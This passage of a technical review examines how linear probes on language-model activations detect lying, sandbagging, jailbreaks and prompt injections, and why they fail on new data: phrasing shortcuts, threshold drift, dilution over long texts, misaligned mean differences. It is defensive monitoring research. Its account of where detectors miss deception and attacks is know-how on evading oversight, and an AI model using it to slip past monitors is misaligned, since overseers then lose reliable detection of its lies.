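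The Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well these directions transferred with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary cosine, but this is still far below 0.98. Class imbalance may explain part of the gap, because the share of lies ranges from 6% to 63% across the five datasets. For logistic probes fitted on single datasets, the R² was 0.82 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.19 for the ordinary cosine. The plain correlation between a probe's scores and the labels did better still, at 0.93. Al Zami and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis cosine with a near-perfect reference reduces to the candidate's own effect size.

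The role-play directions are some of the best evidence on how mean differences transfer between kinds of lying. The next table gives the average AUROC over each model's Liars' Bench datasets. The logistic probe was trained on statements paired with honest and dishonest instructions, and neither method used benchmark data.

| Model | Role-play mean difference | Logistic probe, same layer |
|---|---|---|
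| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.899 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.900 | 0.783 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.441 | 0.498 |

The two detectors differ in training data as well as in fitting method, so we cannot attribute the lead on Llama and Gemma to the mean difference. Both detectors are useless on Qwen. Better role-play did not fix the Qwen direction, and Al Zami and colleagues do not explain why it fails.

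Pooling did not help these directions. On Llama, the average over all ten question families had a mean AUROC of 0.881, while the best single family reached 0.911. Some of that gap comes from picking the best of ten, but a pooled mean difference also has no way to give an unhelpful family less weight. Pooling did help a logistic probe. When trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth kind of lie, it averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. This is better evidence for joint training than the ten-kind result, because the training data did not include the kind of lie being tested.

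Two probes can have a high similarity score because they respond to the same wording rather than to lying. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it does know. The role-play direction scored 0.912 on Llama, but checking only whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies with the identical sentence "I do not know the answer.", the direction fell to 0.721. That is below the 97.5th percentile of random directions, 0.733, so it is no evidence that the direction detects lying. A reference probe fitted on the full dataset could also use the wording, and a high Mahalanobis cosine would then mean only that both probes respond to the same phrase.

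The similarity of two directions also gives no information about the threshold. On the same dataset, the logistic probe ranked lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

### Which components carry over

Yoo and Skapars used principal-component experiments to test which parts of a source probe's direction are worth keeping. Their logistic role-playing probes scored 0.706 on trading reports, 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm that it had not used inside information, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

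A search using target labels chose components from the first 100. Starting with none, it repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target texts, refitting the weights on source data each time. It stopped after adding 8 to 15 components, and the resulting probe was then tested on target texts held out from the search. On the trading reports, its AUROC was within 0.01 of that of a probe trained on the target data. On sandbagging, AUROC rose to about 0.83, compared with 0.869 for a target-trained probe.

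No simple ranking identified these components, and the source probe's weights did not help. Selecting those with the most variance worked only on the easiest target, where the original probe already did well. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target worked fairly well on the trading reports but fell below chance on sandbagging.

The transfer formula suggests why. Written in terms of components, the gap between the target classes' mean scores is

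*w*·δₜ = Σₖ *w*ₖδₜₖ

The components' contributions add in an ordinary sum. A component helps when its source weight *w*ₖ and its target mean difference δₜₖ have the same sign, and hurts when the signs differ. A large value of either one doesn't reveal the sign of the other. Ranking components by target weight can even select the ones that do the most damage, if their source weights have the wrong sign.

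Choosing components with target labels therefore amounts to training on the target, with each weight either kept or set to zero. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 components out of 100. A search over that many subsets might find a good one even if the source weights were mostly noise, and those weights came from only 231 role-playing examples, 59 of them honest. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would show how much the source data contribute. Yoo and Skapars rightly describe their search as an upper bound on transfer.

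The same search would be simpler with a mean-difference probe, because removing one component doesn't change the weights on the others, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### One deception probe or several

If no single direction covers every kind of lie, an operator could run several probes, each matched to one kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training pair contained the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts for different kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, along with control prompts and variations in phrasing. They then evaluated the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

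| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gain from matching varied widely across datasets. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on lies about known facts told under pressure. A probe for concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657 on sandbagging. On another dataset, the generic probe already scored 0.984, which left little room for improvement.

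The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because the best of 16 probes on a given dataset is partly a matter of luck. Natarajan and colleagues therefore chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. They also generated test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so that they knew the matching probe in advance. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the generic probe in 12. Matching clearly helps, but knowing the kind of deception does not reliably identify one of the three best probes.

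The choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. A mean-difference probe should behave the same way, because the same statement appears in both classes. Its content cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other, so the direction consists of whatever the two prompts change.

Natarajan and colleagues also computed the correlation between every two probes' scores across all the evaluation texts, which is the same quantity as the Mahalanobis cosine. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, so running all six would add little.

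The alternative is to train one probe on every known kind of lie together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that this works about as well as the best specialised probes, and it needs only one threshold. Joint training is therefore more attractive for logistic probes when labelled examples of each kind exist. The case for several probes is stronger with mean differences, because pooling averages the directions for the different kinds of lie, and the resulting probe can rank lies and truths in reverse for a kind with a short mean difference.

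Using separate probes increases false alarms. Sixteen independent probes that each flag 1% of honest replies would together flag about 15% of them. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag no more than about 0.06%, and many lies go undetected at a threshold that strict. Even when the cutoff was set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest replies, the role-play direction of Al Zami and colleagues caught only 47% of the lies on Llama and 2% on Qwen.

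## Transfer to unseen attacks and production traffic

Operators also use probes to look for attacks in the text a model receives. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model processes for a user, such as an email. New attacks keep appearing, so a monitor has to recognise some that were not in its training data. Most of the published tests below use logistic or support-vector probes, and only one uses a true mean difference.

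Many attack benchmarks cannot show whether a probe failed because of a misplaced threshold or a bad direction. Resetting a misplaced threshold is enough because attacks still score higher than ordinary texts, but with a bad direction they no longer reliably do.

### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained support-vector probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models. The harmless examples were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Wang and colleagues then applied them, with the threshold unchanged, to harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, none of which were used in training. The table gives the share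 of each new set that the probes flagged in three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
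| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Across all seven models, the probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. The paper calls these figures accuracies, but every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench is harmful, so the figures are recall at one fixed threshold. Recall alone is not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred. For example, all the new scores might have dropped below the threshold but kept their ranking.

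The Dolly column suggests that at least part of the failure lies in the probe's direction, not just its threshold. If a direction is good and both classes have a similar spread, recall exceeds the false positive rate at every threshold. Yet in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. For Gemma 3 27B trained on BeaverTailsEval, 83.5% of HarmBench prompts score below the threshold and 20.8% of Dolly prompts score above it. Every pair drawn from those two groups is misranked, which amounts to at least 17% of all pairs, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.83. If the scores were normal with equal variances, the AUROC would be about 0.46.

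Sentence form could be responsible. The harmful examples in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, and the harmless ones in Alpaca are mostly instructions. AdvBench, however, consists of harmful instructions, and Dolly contains many harmless questions. A probe that associated questions with harm would therefore flag more of Dolly than of AdvBench. Three of the seven probes in the ForbiddenQuestions condition did so, by a factor of more than four. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not vary sentence form on its own.

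### Harmless rewrites, paraphrases and alarming words

In a second set of experiments on what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes whose training data included other harmful prompts from the same dataset classified the originals almost perfectly, but they also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

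For a mean-difference probe, such a result would have a simple meaning. Suppose the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones by *c* because of their meaning and by *v* because of their phrasing, so that the mean difference is *c* + *v*. A rewrite removes *c* and keeps *v*. Relative to the midpoint threshold, the average rewrite then scores

(*c* + *v*)·*v* − ½|*c* + *v*|² = ½(|*v*|² − |*c*|²)

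The average rewrite is above the threshold exactly when phrasing affects the activations more than meaning does, regardless of the angle between the two effects. The same comparison determined whether truth probes reversed on negated statements. Wang and colleagues used support-vector probes, which weight the two effects differently, so the formula applies to their probes only loosely.

The probes flagged at most 17% of the harmless rewrites after GPT-4o paraphrased them. The rewrites were harmless before and after paraphrasing, so their phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Individual words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded prompts. But Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful requests the probes would miss if paraphrased.

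The type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, a logistic probe and a small neural network also classified only 23% to 30% of the rewrites correctly. Using the first or middle layer instead of the last gave recall between 23% and 46% on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not try a mean difference or a Fisher direction, but both would probably have the same problem if phrasing almost always distinguishes the classes in the source data.

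The models themselves could identify harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether each prompt was safe, all three answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset. The models had not been trained for this task on the misleading data used to train the probes.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested logistic probes on 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password and ordinary text. The probe reads the last token of the user's message, at the final layer in Llama 3.1 8B and at a chosen layer in three other models. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin merged two similar datasets, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn, training a probe on the others and testing it on the one held out.

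| Model | AUROC in ordinary cross-validation | AUROC on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the 8.0 to 16.5 point loss may not be a direction failure, even though AUROC normally doesn't depend on the threshold. Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before computing the AUROC, so most pairs compare an attack from one dataset with an ordinary text from another. If every text in one dataset scores too low, its attacks rank below ordinary texts from other datasets, and the pooled AUROC falls even if the ranking within each dataset is perfect. The 17 probes also differ slightly from one another, which adds further offsets between their scores.

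Results within datasets distinguish the two failures better, but only six datasets contain both classes. Their AUROCs on Llama ranged from 0.994 for the safeguard dataset down to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of prompt injections on which the probe's direction clearly fails.

Thresholds failed as well. The best cutoff on the probe's 0-to-1 scale was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. On deepset, the default cutoff of 0.5 cost 8 points of F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On safeguard it cost less than 1. (BIPIA's low best cutoff is less informative, because 95% of its texts are attacks and F1 then rewards flagging nearly everything.)

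For the eleven datasets with a single class, we have only recall or the false positive rate at the cutoff of 0.5. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, and 43% of those in HarmBench. The Qwen 3.5 2B probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Reading the Llama activation four tokens later, at the end of the chat template, raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of email injections. We can't tell from these figures whether the scores had shifted relative to the cutoff or the probe had failed to rank attacks above benign inputs.

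#### Do dataset shortcuts explain the loss?

In a dataset with only one class, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A classifier trained on the same Llama activations identified a text's dataset with 89% accuracy. The probe may therefore rely on spurious directions that identify datasets.

Fomin tested this idea on a second probe, which used sparse autoencoder features from layer 27. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight by at least half or reversed its sign. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts. Removing all 14 lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

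The result is evidence against the explanation that a few identifiable features cause the failure. It is weaker evidence against spurious directions as a cause in general. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and Fomin suggests that others compensate for the missing ones. The effect *v* of an attribute such as email formatting could also be spread across hundreds of features, so removing a few would leave most of it in place.

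In another experiment, Fomin removed from the raw activations 16 directions that distinguish the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Results varied widely by dataset, and accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

An extension of the attribute decomposition shows why the removal could hurt even if spurious directions caused the whole gap. Write the average activation of dataset *d* as

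*m* + *a*_d *c* + *u*_d

where *a*_d is the share of attacks in the dataset, *c* is the effect of being an attack, and *u*_d is whatever is peculiar to that dataset. Datasets of pure attacks differ from datasets of ordinary text by *c* as well as by their peculiarities, so directions that distinguish datasets partly contain *c*. Removing them discards some of the signal along with the spurious part. Fomin reaches a similar view, that the two kinds of information overlap.

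Spurious attributes may not fully explain the loss of accuracy, though. Knowing which mixed dataset an example comes from does not reveal its label, yet the probe also lost 12.5 points of accuracy on the mixed datasets other than BIPIA. When Fomin held out both sets of harmful requests together, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. This looks more like the effect of a subtype of attack missing from the training data than of an attribute that no longer predicts the label. For a mean-difference probe, each class's average activation in each mixed dataset could be used to compare the two explanations directly, but the paper does not report these averages.

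#### A classifier built from class means and covariance

Fomin also tried a classifier closely related to the Fisher direction. It assigns each text to the class whose average is nearer in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for covariance. This classifier labeled 76.0% of held-out texts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the logistic probe.

The distance-based classifier's whole deficit comes from two injection datasets, BIPIA and LLMail. It was right 32% of the time on BIPIA and 34% on LLMail, compared with 63% and 71% for the logistic probe. On the other fifteen datasets, weighted by size, it was more accurate than the logistic probe, at 89.5% to 86.7%. It also raised fewer false alarms on all five collections of ordinary text, so it may have used a stricter threshold, which could partly explain its low recall on injections. No AUROC is available to check this. The comparison gives no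 general reason to prefer logistic regression for unseen attacks, and it doesn't test the plain mean difference.

### A true mean difference on unseen attack sources

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) contains the only test of a true mean difference. It uses 13 benchmarks of the same kinds, nine of which contain attacks, and a late layer in each of three models. David and Fomin held out each attack source in turn and computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of ordinary texts from the average for all the other attack sources. They then measured how well this direction ranked the held-out attacks above a shared pool of ordinary texts.

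The AUROC was 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 on Qwen 3.5 9B, but only 0.74 on Gemma 4 12B. On Gemma, David and Fomin also found that the mean differences for the individual attack sources were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.18. When they appended a short, fixed text to every prompt and read the activation at the end of that text, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. When the appended text was a request to classify the prompt, the average cosine rose to 0.90.

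According to the transfer formula, the change of angle is more than large enough to explain the gain. Suppose the nine sources' mean differences have equal length. The average of eight of them then has a cosine of 0.34 with the ninth if every pair has a cosine of 0.18, and 0.94 if every pair has a cosine of 0.90. With nothing else changed, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 2.8 times as high in the second case. The measured AUROCs correspond to ratios of 0.9 and 2.1, so the actual ratio became 2.3 times as high. This is the clearest published case of a mean-difference probe that failed on new attacks because the mean differences pointed in different directions.

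Logistic probes did not show the same weakness on Gemma. Without an appended text, their AUROC averaged 0.92 across the nine datasets, compared with 0.90 on Llama and 0.94 on Qwen. The mean difference was slightly better than the logistic probe on Llama and Qwen but much worse on Gemma. As with pooled kinds of lying, the logistic probe seems to work better than the mean difference when the mean differences point in different directions. The comparison is rough because the mean-difference test may have used the same ordinary texts for fitting and testing.

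The test also changes only the attacks and keeps the same pool of ordinary texts. The mean difference for each of the nine sources subtracts that pool's average activation, so anything peculiar to the pool appears in all nine directions and helps align them. An AUROC of 0.93 against this pool doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of ordinary traffic.

#### Asking the model to classify the prompt

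The paper's main experiments concern the wording of the appended text and use logistic probes that read the text's last token. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, across the nine held-out attack datasets.

| Appended text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
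| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Meaningless labels raised the AUROC about as much as meaningful ones. Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that describing the task to the model improves a probe under distribution shift. David and Fomin note that this earlier work tested only one closed model, GPT-4o, on a limited shift within one dataset, and used only meaningful instructions. The newer results suggest that asking the model to classify matters more for ranking than which categories the request names.

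Appending any text raised the AUROC of the mean-difference direction on Gemma to about 0.93, even when the text did not ask for a classification. This may be because a shared ending makes the final activation depend less on how each dataset's texts end. If so, appending text works like balancing an attribute across the classes, but does not require identifying the attribute.

### Recall at a strict threshold

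The appended texts affected recall at a strict threshold differently from AUROC. On Llama, asking for the labels A and B raised the average AUROC by 3.6 points but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 31% to 23%. Asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised recall to 51%. The effects on AUROC and recall differed most on AdvBench, where adding the A/B request left AUROC at 0.98 but lowered recall from 78% to 37%. David and Fomin caution that recall is noisy at such a strict threshold.

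Even with the malicious/benign request, the probes missed most attacks at a 1% false positive rate, with average recall of 35% on Qwen and 42% on Gemma. David and Fomin compare these results with McKenzie and colleagues (2025), whose probes for high-stakes conversations reached 43% recall at the same false positive rate under distribution shift. The best language-model monitor in that study reached about 55%, so low recall is not specific to probes.

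#### Thresholds set on the wrong ordinary text

The 1% in such figures refers to the ordinary texts in the test, but an operator has to set the threshold beforehand, on texts that may not resemble real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained a logistic probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, at a layer chosen by cross-validation, and tested it on 12 families of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They first set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then reset it on about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages.

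| Model | Mean AUROC | Ordinary ToxicChat prompts flagged at the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught at the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught at the 5% ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught at the 1% ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
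| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The Dolly threshold produced 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as intended. The small sample explains only part of the excess, because chance alone would rarely push the rate above 9%. Real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly prompts, some of which were also among the probe's harmless training examples. A mean-difference probe's midpoint threshold is vulnerable to the same error.

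Resetting the threshold fixed the false alarms but lowered recall, which had partly depended on the threshold that caused them. On Llama 2, recall fell from 95% to 71% with the same probe direction and the same attacks. The original threshold failed on ordinary traffic, and fixing it would not have required labels for new attacks.

The same type of probe failed in both ways on one family of jailbreaks, SAA. On Llama 3, the probe's AUROC was 0.586, so it ranked these attacks above ordinary prompts only slightly more often than chance. On Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.882, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the probe caught only 0.2% of the attacks. If the scores for attacks and ordinary prompts were normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.882 would give recall of about 51% at a 5% false-positive rate.

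Unequal variances can explain the difference. In the released SAA data, all the prompts share one underlying request, so their scores probably lie close together. In the extreme case where every attack gets the same score and 88.2% of ordinary prompts score lower, the AUROC is 0.882. A threshold that flags only the top 5% of ordinary prompts is above that score, so recall is zero. If the operator accepted false alarms on 12% of ordinary prompts, recall would rise to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues observed such a jump in another detector, whose recall on this family rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

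### From short prompts to very long ones

Production traffic also varies widely in length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind trained most of them on short texts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test texts combined a request with whole software repositories, and the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Google DeepMind set each probe's threshold on separate short texts to minimise a weighted error in which flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack.

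| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, scores averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average of the scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

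The linear probes use logistic regression. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily and, in this study, first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it is less like a mean-difference probe than the linear probes are.

#### What averaging does

Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose *k* of a text's *n* tokens belong to the harmful request and score higher by *s* than they otherwise would. The request then raises the text's average score by *ks*/*n*. If the token scores have variance *q* and are independent, the average has variance *q*/*n*, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

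(*ks*/*n*) / √(*q*/*n*) = *ks* / √(*qn*)

Going from 1,000 tokens to 900,000 reduces the gap between the classes by a factor of 900 and the ratio by a factor of 30. A ratio of 4 becomes 0.13, and the AUROC falls from nearly 1 to 0.54. Real token scores are not independent, and variation that affects a whole text, such as the code's programming language, does not average out, so the ratio can fall further.

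In the transfer formula, the target mean difference keeps its direction but becomes much shorter. Both classes' average scores also move towards the average score of code, which the old threshold was not designed for. A mean-difference probe applied to token averages has the same problem, because the score of an average activation is the average of the token scores.

The measured rates are consistent with this account but do not prove that the ranking failed. The averaged probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of ordinary long texts, so nearly all the scores in both classes were below the threshold. The two rates therefore give little information about how well the probe ranked attacks above ordinary texts within that range.

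#### What taking the maximum does

With maximum pooling, one short passage can raise an alarm however long the text is, because the rest of the text doesn't dilute its score. The moving-average probe in the table is a linear probe trained in the same way as the averaged one, but it pools scores differently at test time. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks. The direction could evidently detect the harmful passage, but averaging had diluted its score.

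However, longer ordinary texts have more chances to produce a high score. If each token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a text of 900,000 tokens 8.6% of the time. The 13.6% false positive rate therefore seems largely due to a threshold that is too low for long texts. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, the two error rates on long texts would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99.

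Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the noise in each candidate score while mostly preserving the score of a harmful passage. Together with the attention mechanism, this reduced missed attacks to 3.0% and false alarms to 1.2%, close to the results of training on long texts. A mean-difference probe could use the same windows, though the table does not show how well they work without attention.

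Better pooling solved the problem of length but did not make the probe reliable on new attacks. On a collection of existing jailbreaks, the averaged linear probe missed 70% of attacks, the moving-average probe 3.0% and the windowed attention probe 2.4%. But the moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8% for the averaged probe, so some of its extra recall came from flagging more inputs overall. The windowed attention probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives.

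### Noticing that an attack source is new

A different approach is to detect when the attacks change. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) monitor a stream of attack prompts for a new source, without judging whether any single prompt is harmful. They reduce the activations to at most 32 dimensions and measure each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average of each known attack source. For each source, they then calculate the share of its own prompts that lie at least as far from that average. The monitor reports a new source if these shares stay low for every known source over a window of ten prompts, three times in a row.

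The evaluation used four models and eleven attack methods, holding out one method at a time and setting thresholds only on known methods. The windowed monitor detected 46% of streams that switched to an unseen method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. With only eleven methods, the uncertainty is wide, from 34% to 63% for the windowed monitor and from 49% to 79% for the accumulating version.

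Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Detection correlated at 0.98 with separation from the nearest known method. But Qian and colleagues computed the separation from the same scores that trigger the alarm, so a high correlation was almost inevitable.

A harmfulness probe might still catch the attacks these monitors missed, because an attack close to a known source may be hard to recognise as new but easy to recognise as an attack. Conversely, a source can lie far from all the known ones in directions orthogonal to the probe, which leaves the probe's scores unchanged. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama 2, adding the two monitors to an existing prompt filter raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 30% to 37% and 40%, assuming that closer review stops every prompt it receives. The filter and the monitors evidently caught partly different attacks, as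 one would expect if being unfamiliar and scoring low on a detector are separate properties.

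## What can be predicted before the target data are labelled

Operators usually have plenty of target texts long before anyone labels them. They can use the unlabelled texts to compute some of the quantities that determine a mean-difference probe's performance, but not the most important one.

| Data needed | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Source data only | the mean difference δₛ, its sampling error, the source AUROC, the original threshold |
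| Unlabelled target texts | the average score, the total variance of the scores, the total covariance, the share of texts flagged |
| Target labels | the gap between the classes' mean scores, the within-class variance, the AUROC |

If both classes have the same score variance σ², a share π of the texts are positive and the classes' mean scores are *g* apart, the total variance of the scores is

V = σ² + π(1 − π)*g*²

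Unlabelled texts give V but not how much of it is noise and how much is signal. Suppose V is 2. Even if the operator also knows that σ² is 1 and the classes are equally common, this only shows that *g*² is 4, so the gap could be 2 or −2 and the AUROC 0.92 or 0.08 respectively.

### Identical inputs with opposite labels

Without an assumption about how source and target are related, no method that uses only source data and unlabelled target texts can determine whether a probe's AUROC on the target is *a* or 1 − *a*. Swapping every label in any target dataset produces a second dataset with the same inputs, and therefore the same probe scores, but changes the AUROC from *a* to 1 − *a*. The method has to predict the same AUROC for both datasets, so its prediction is wrong by at least |*a* − ½| for one of them.

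This happens with real activations in Jayabahu's secret-bit experiment. In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposite labels for the same prompts, so a probe's AUROCs for the two always add up to 1.

Good validation results on source data don't help predict whether a probe will fail on the target data. Jayabahu scored the same rival conversations with two logistic probes, both perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations. The probe fitted under the same system prompt as the rival conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit, while the one fitted under a different prompt had an AUROC of 0.986. Matching the source data more closely to the target therefore did not prevent failure either.

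Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method could supply the reference direction for their Mahalanobis cosine without target labels. Such a method might find the right line, but it would still need outside information to determine which end is positive.

### Estimating how common positives are

Under prior shift, the AUROC stays the same. The operator needs the new share of positives to set the threshold and work out how many alarms will be correct.

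A mean-difference probe allows a simple estimate. If negatives average *m*₀ on held-out source texts and positives average *m*₀ + *g*, the average target score is *m*₀ + π*g*, so

π = (average target score − *m*₀) / *g*

When positives are rare, the standard error of their estimated share from *n* target texts is about 1/(*s*√*n*), where *s* is the signal-to-noise ratio. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is 0.005, which is too large to estimate a true share of 0.001.

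Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a version in 2018 that uses the classifier's decisions instead of its scores. If the probe flags a share *r* of source positives, *q* of source negatives and *f* of all target texts, the estimated share of positives in the target is π = (*f* − *q*)/(*r* − *q*). With *r* = 0.9, *q* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.01089, the estimate is 0.001. But if the true share is 0.001 and the false positive rate has risen to 1.1% in the target, *f* becomes 0.01189 and the estimate is about 0.002, twice the true share.

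The other main approach, which Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses probabilities and an algorithm called expectation-maximisation:

1. Convert each score to a probability. For a mean-difference probe, this means fitting a one-dimensional logistic curve to held-out source scores.
2. Start with the source share of positives as the estimate.
3. Multiply each target text's odds of being positive by the ratio of the estimated prior odds to the source prior odds, and convert back to probabilities.
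4. Average these probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 3 until it stops changing.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found this approach significantly better than the confusion-matrix one when the probabilities were well calibrated. The paper's own method did better still, but its tests used images of digits and objects. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) deliberately distorted a model's probabilities. The estimate became less accurate as calibration worsened, though it stayed far closer to the truth than making no correction. Those probabilities were the outputs of models choosing among fixed answers, not probe scores.

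A monitor for rare misbehaviour is also an extreme case for these methods. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tested them with a standard protocol that draws the share of positives in the target data uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in a hundred falls below 1%.

None of these estimates shows when its assumption has failed. If a new prompt format raises every score by a tenth of *g*, the first formula's estimate of the share of positives rises by 10 percentage points, even if the true share is unchanged.

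### Reweighting source texts

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can correct the class averages for the changed mix of inputs. In practice it takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source texts from unlabelled target texts.
2. Convert its odds into a weight for each source text, which estimates the ratio of target density to source density.
3. Recompute the two class averages with these weights and subtract them.
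4. Estimate the target AUROC as the weighted share of held-out source pairs that the new direction ranks correctly.

The method requires a strict covariate shift and source examples of every kind of target text. It also reduces the effective number of texts to (Σ*w*ᵢ)²/Σ*w*ᵢ², where *w*ᵢ is the weight of text *i*. In the earlier moderation example, the weights of ¼ and 4 leave 31% of the original number.

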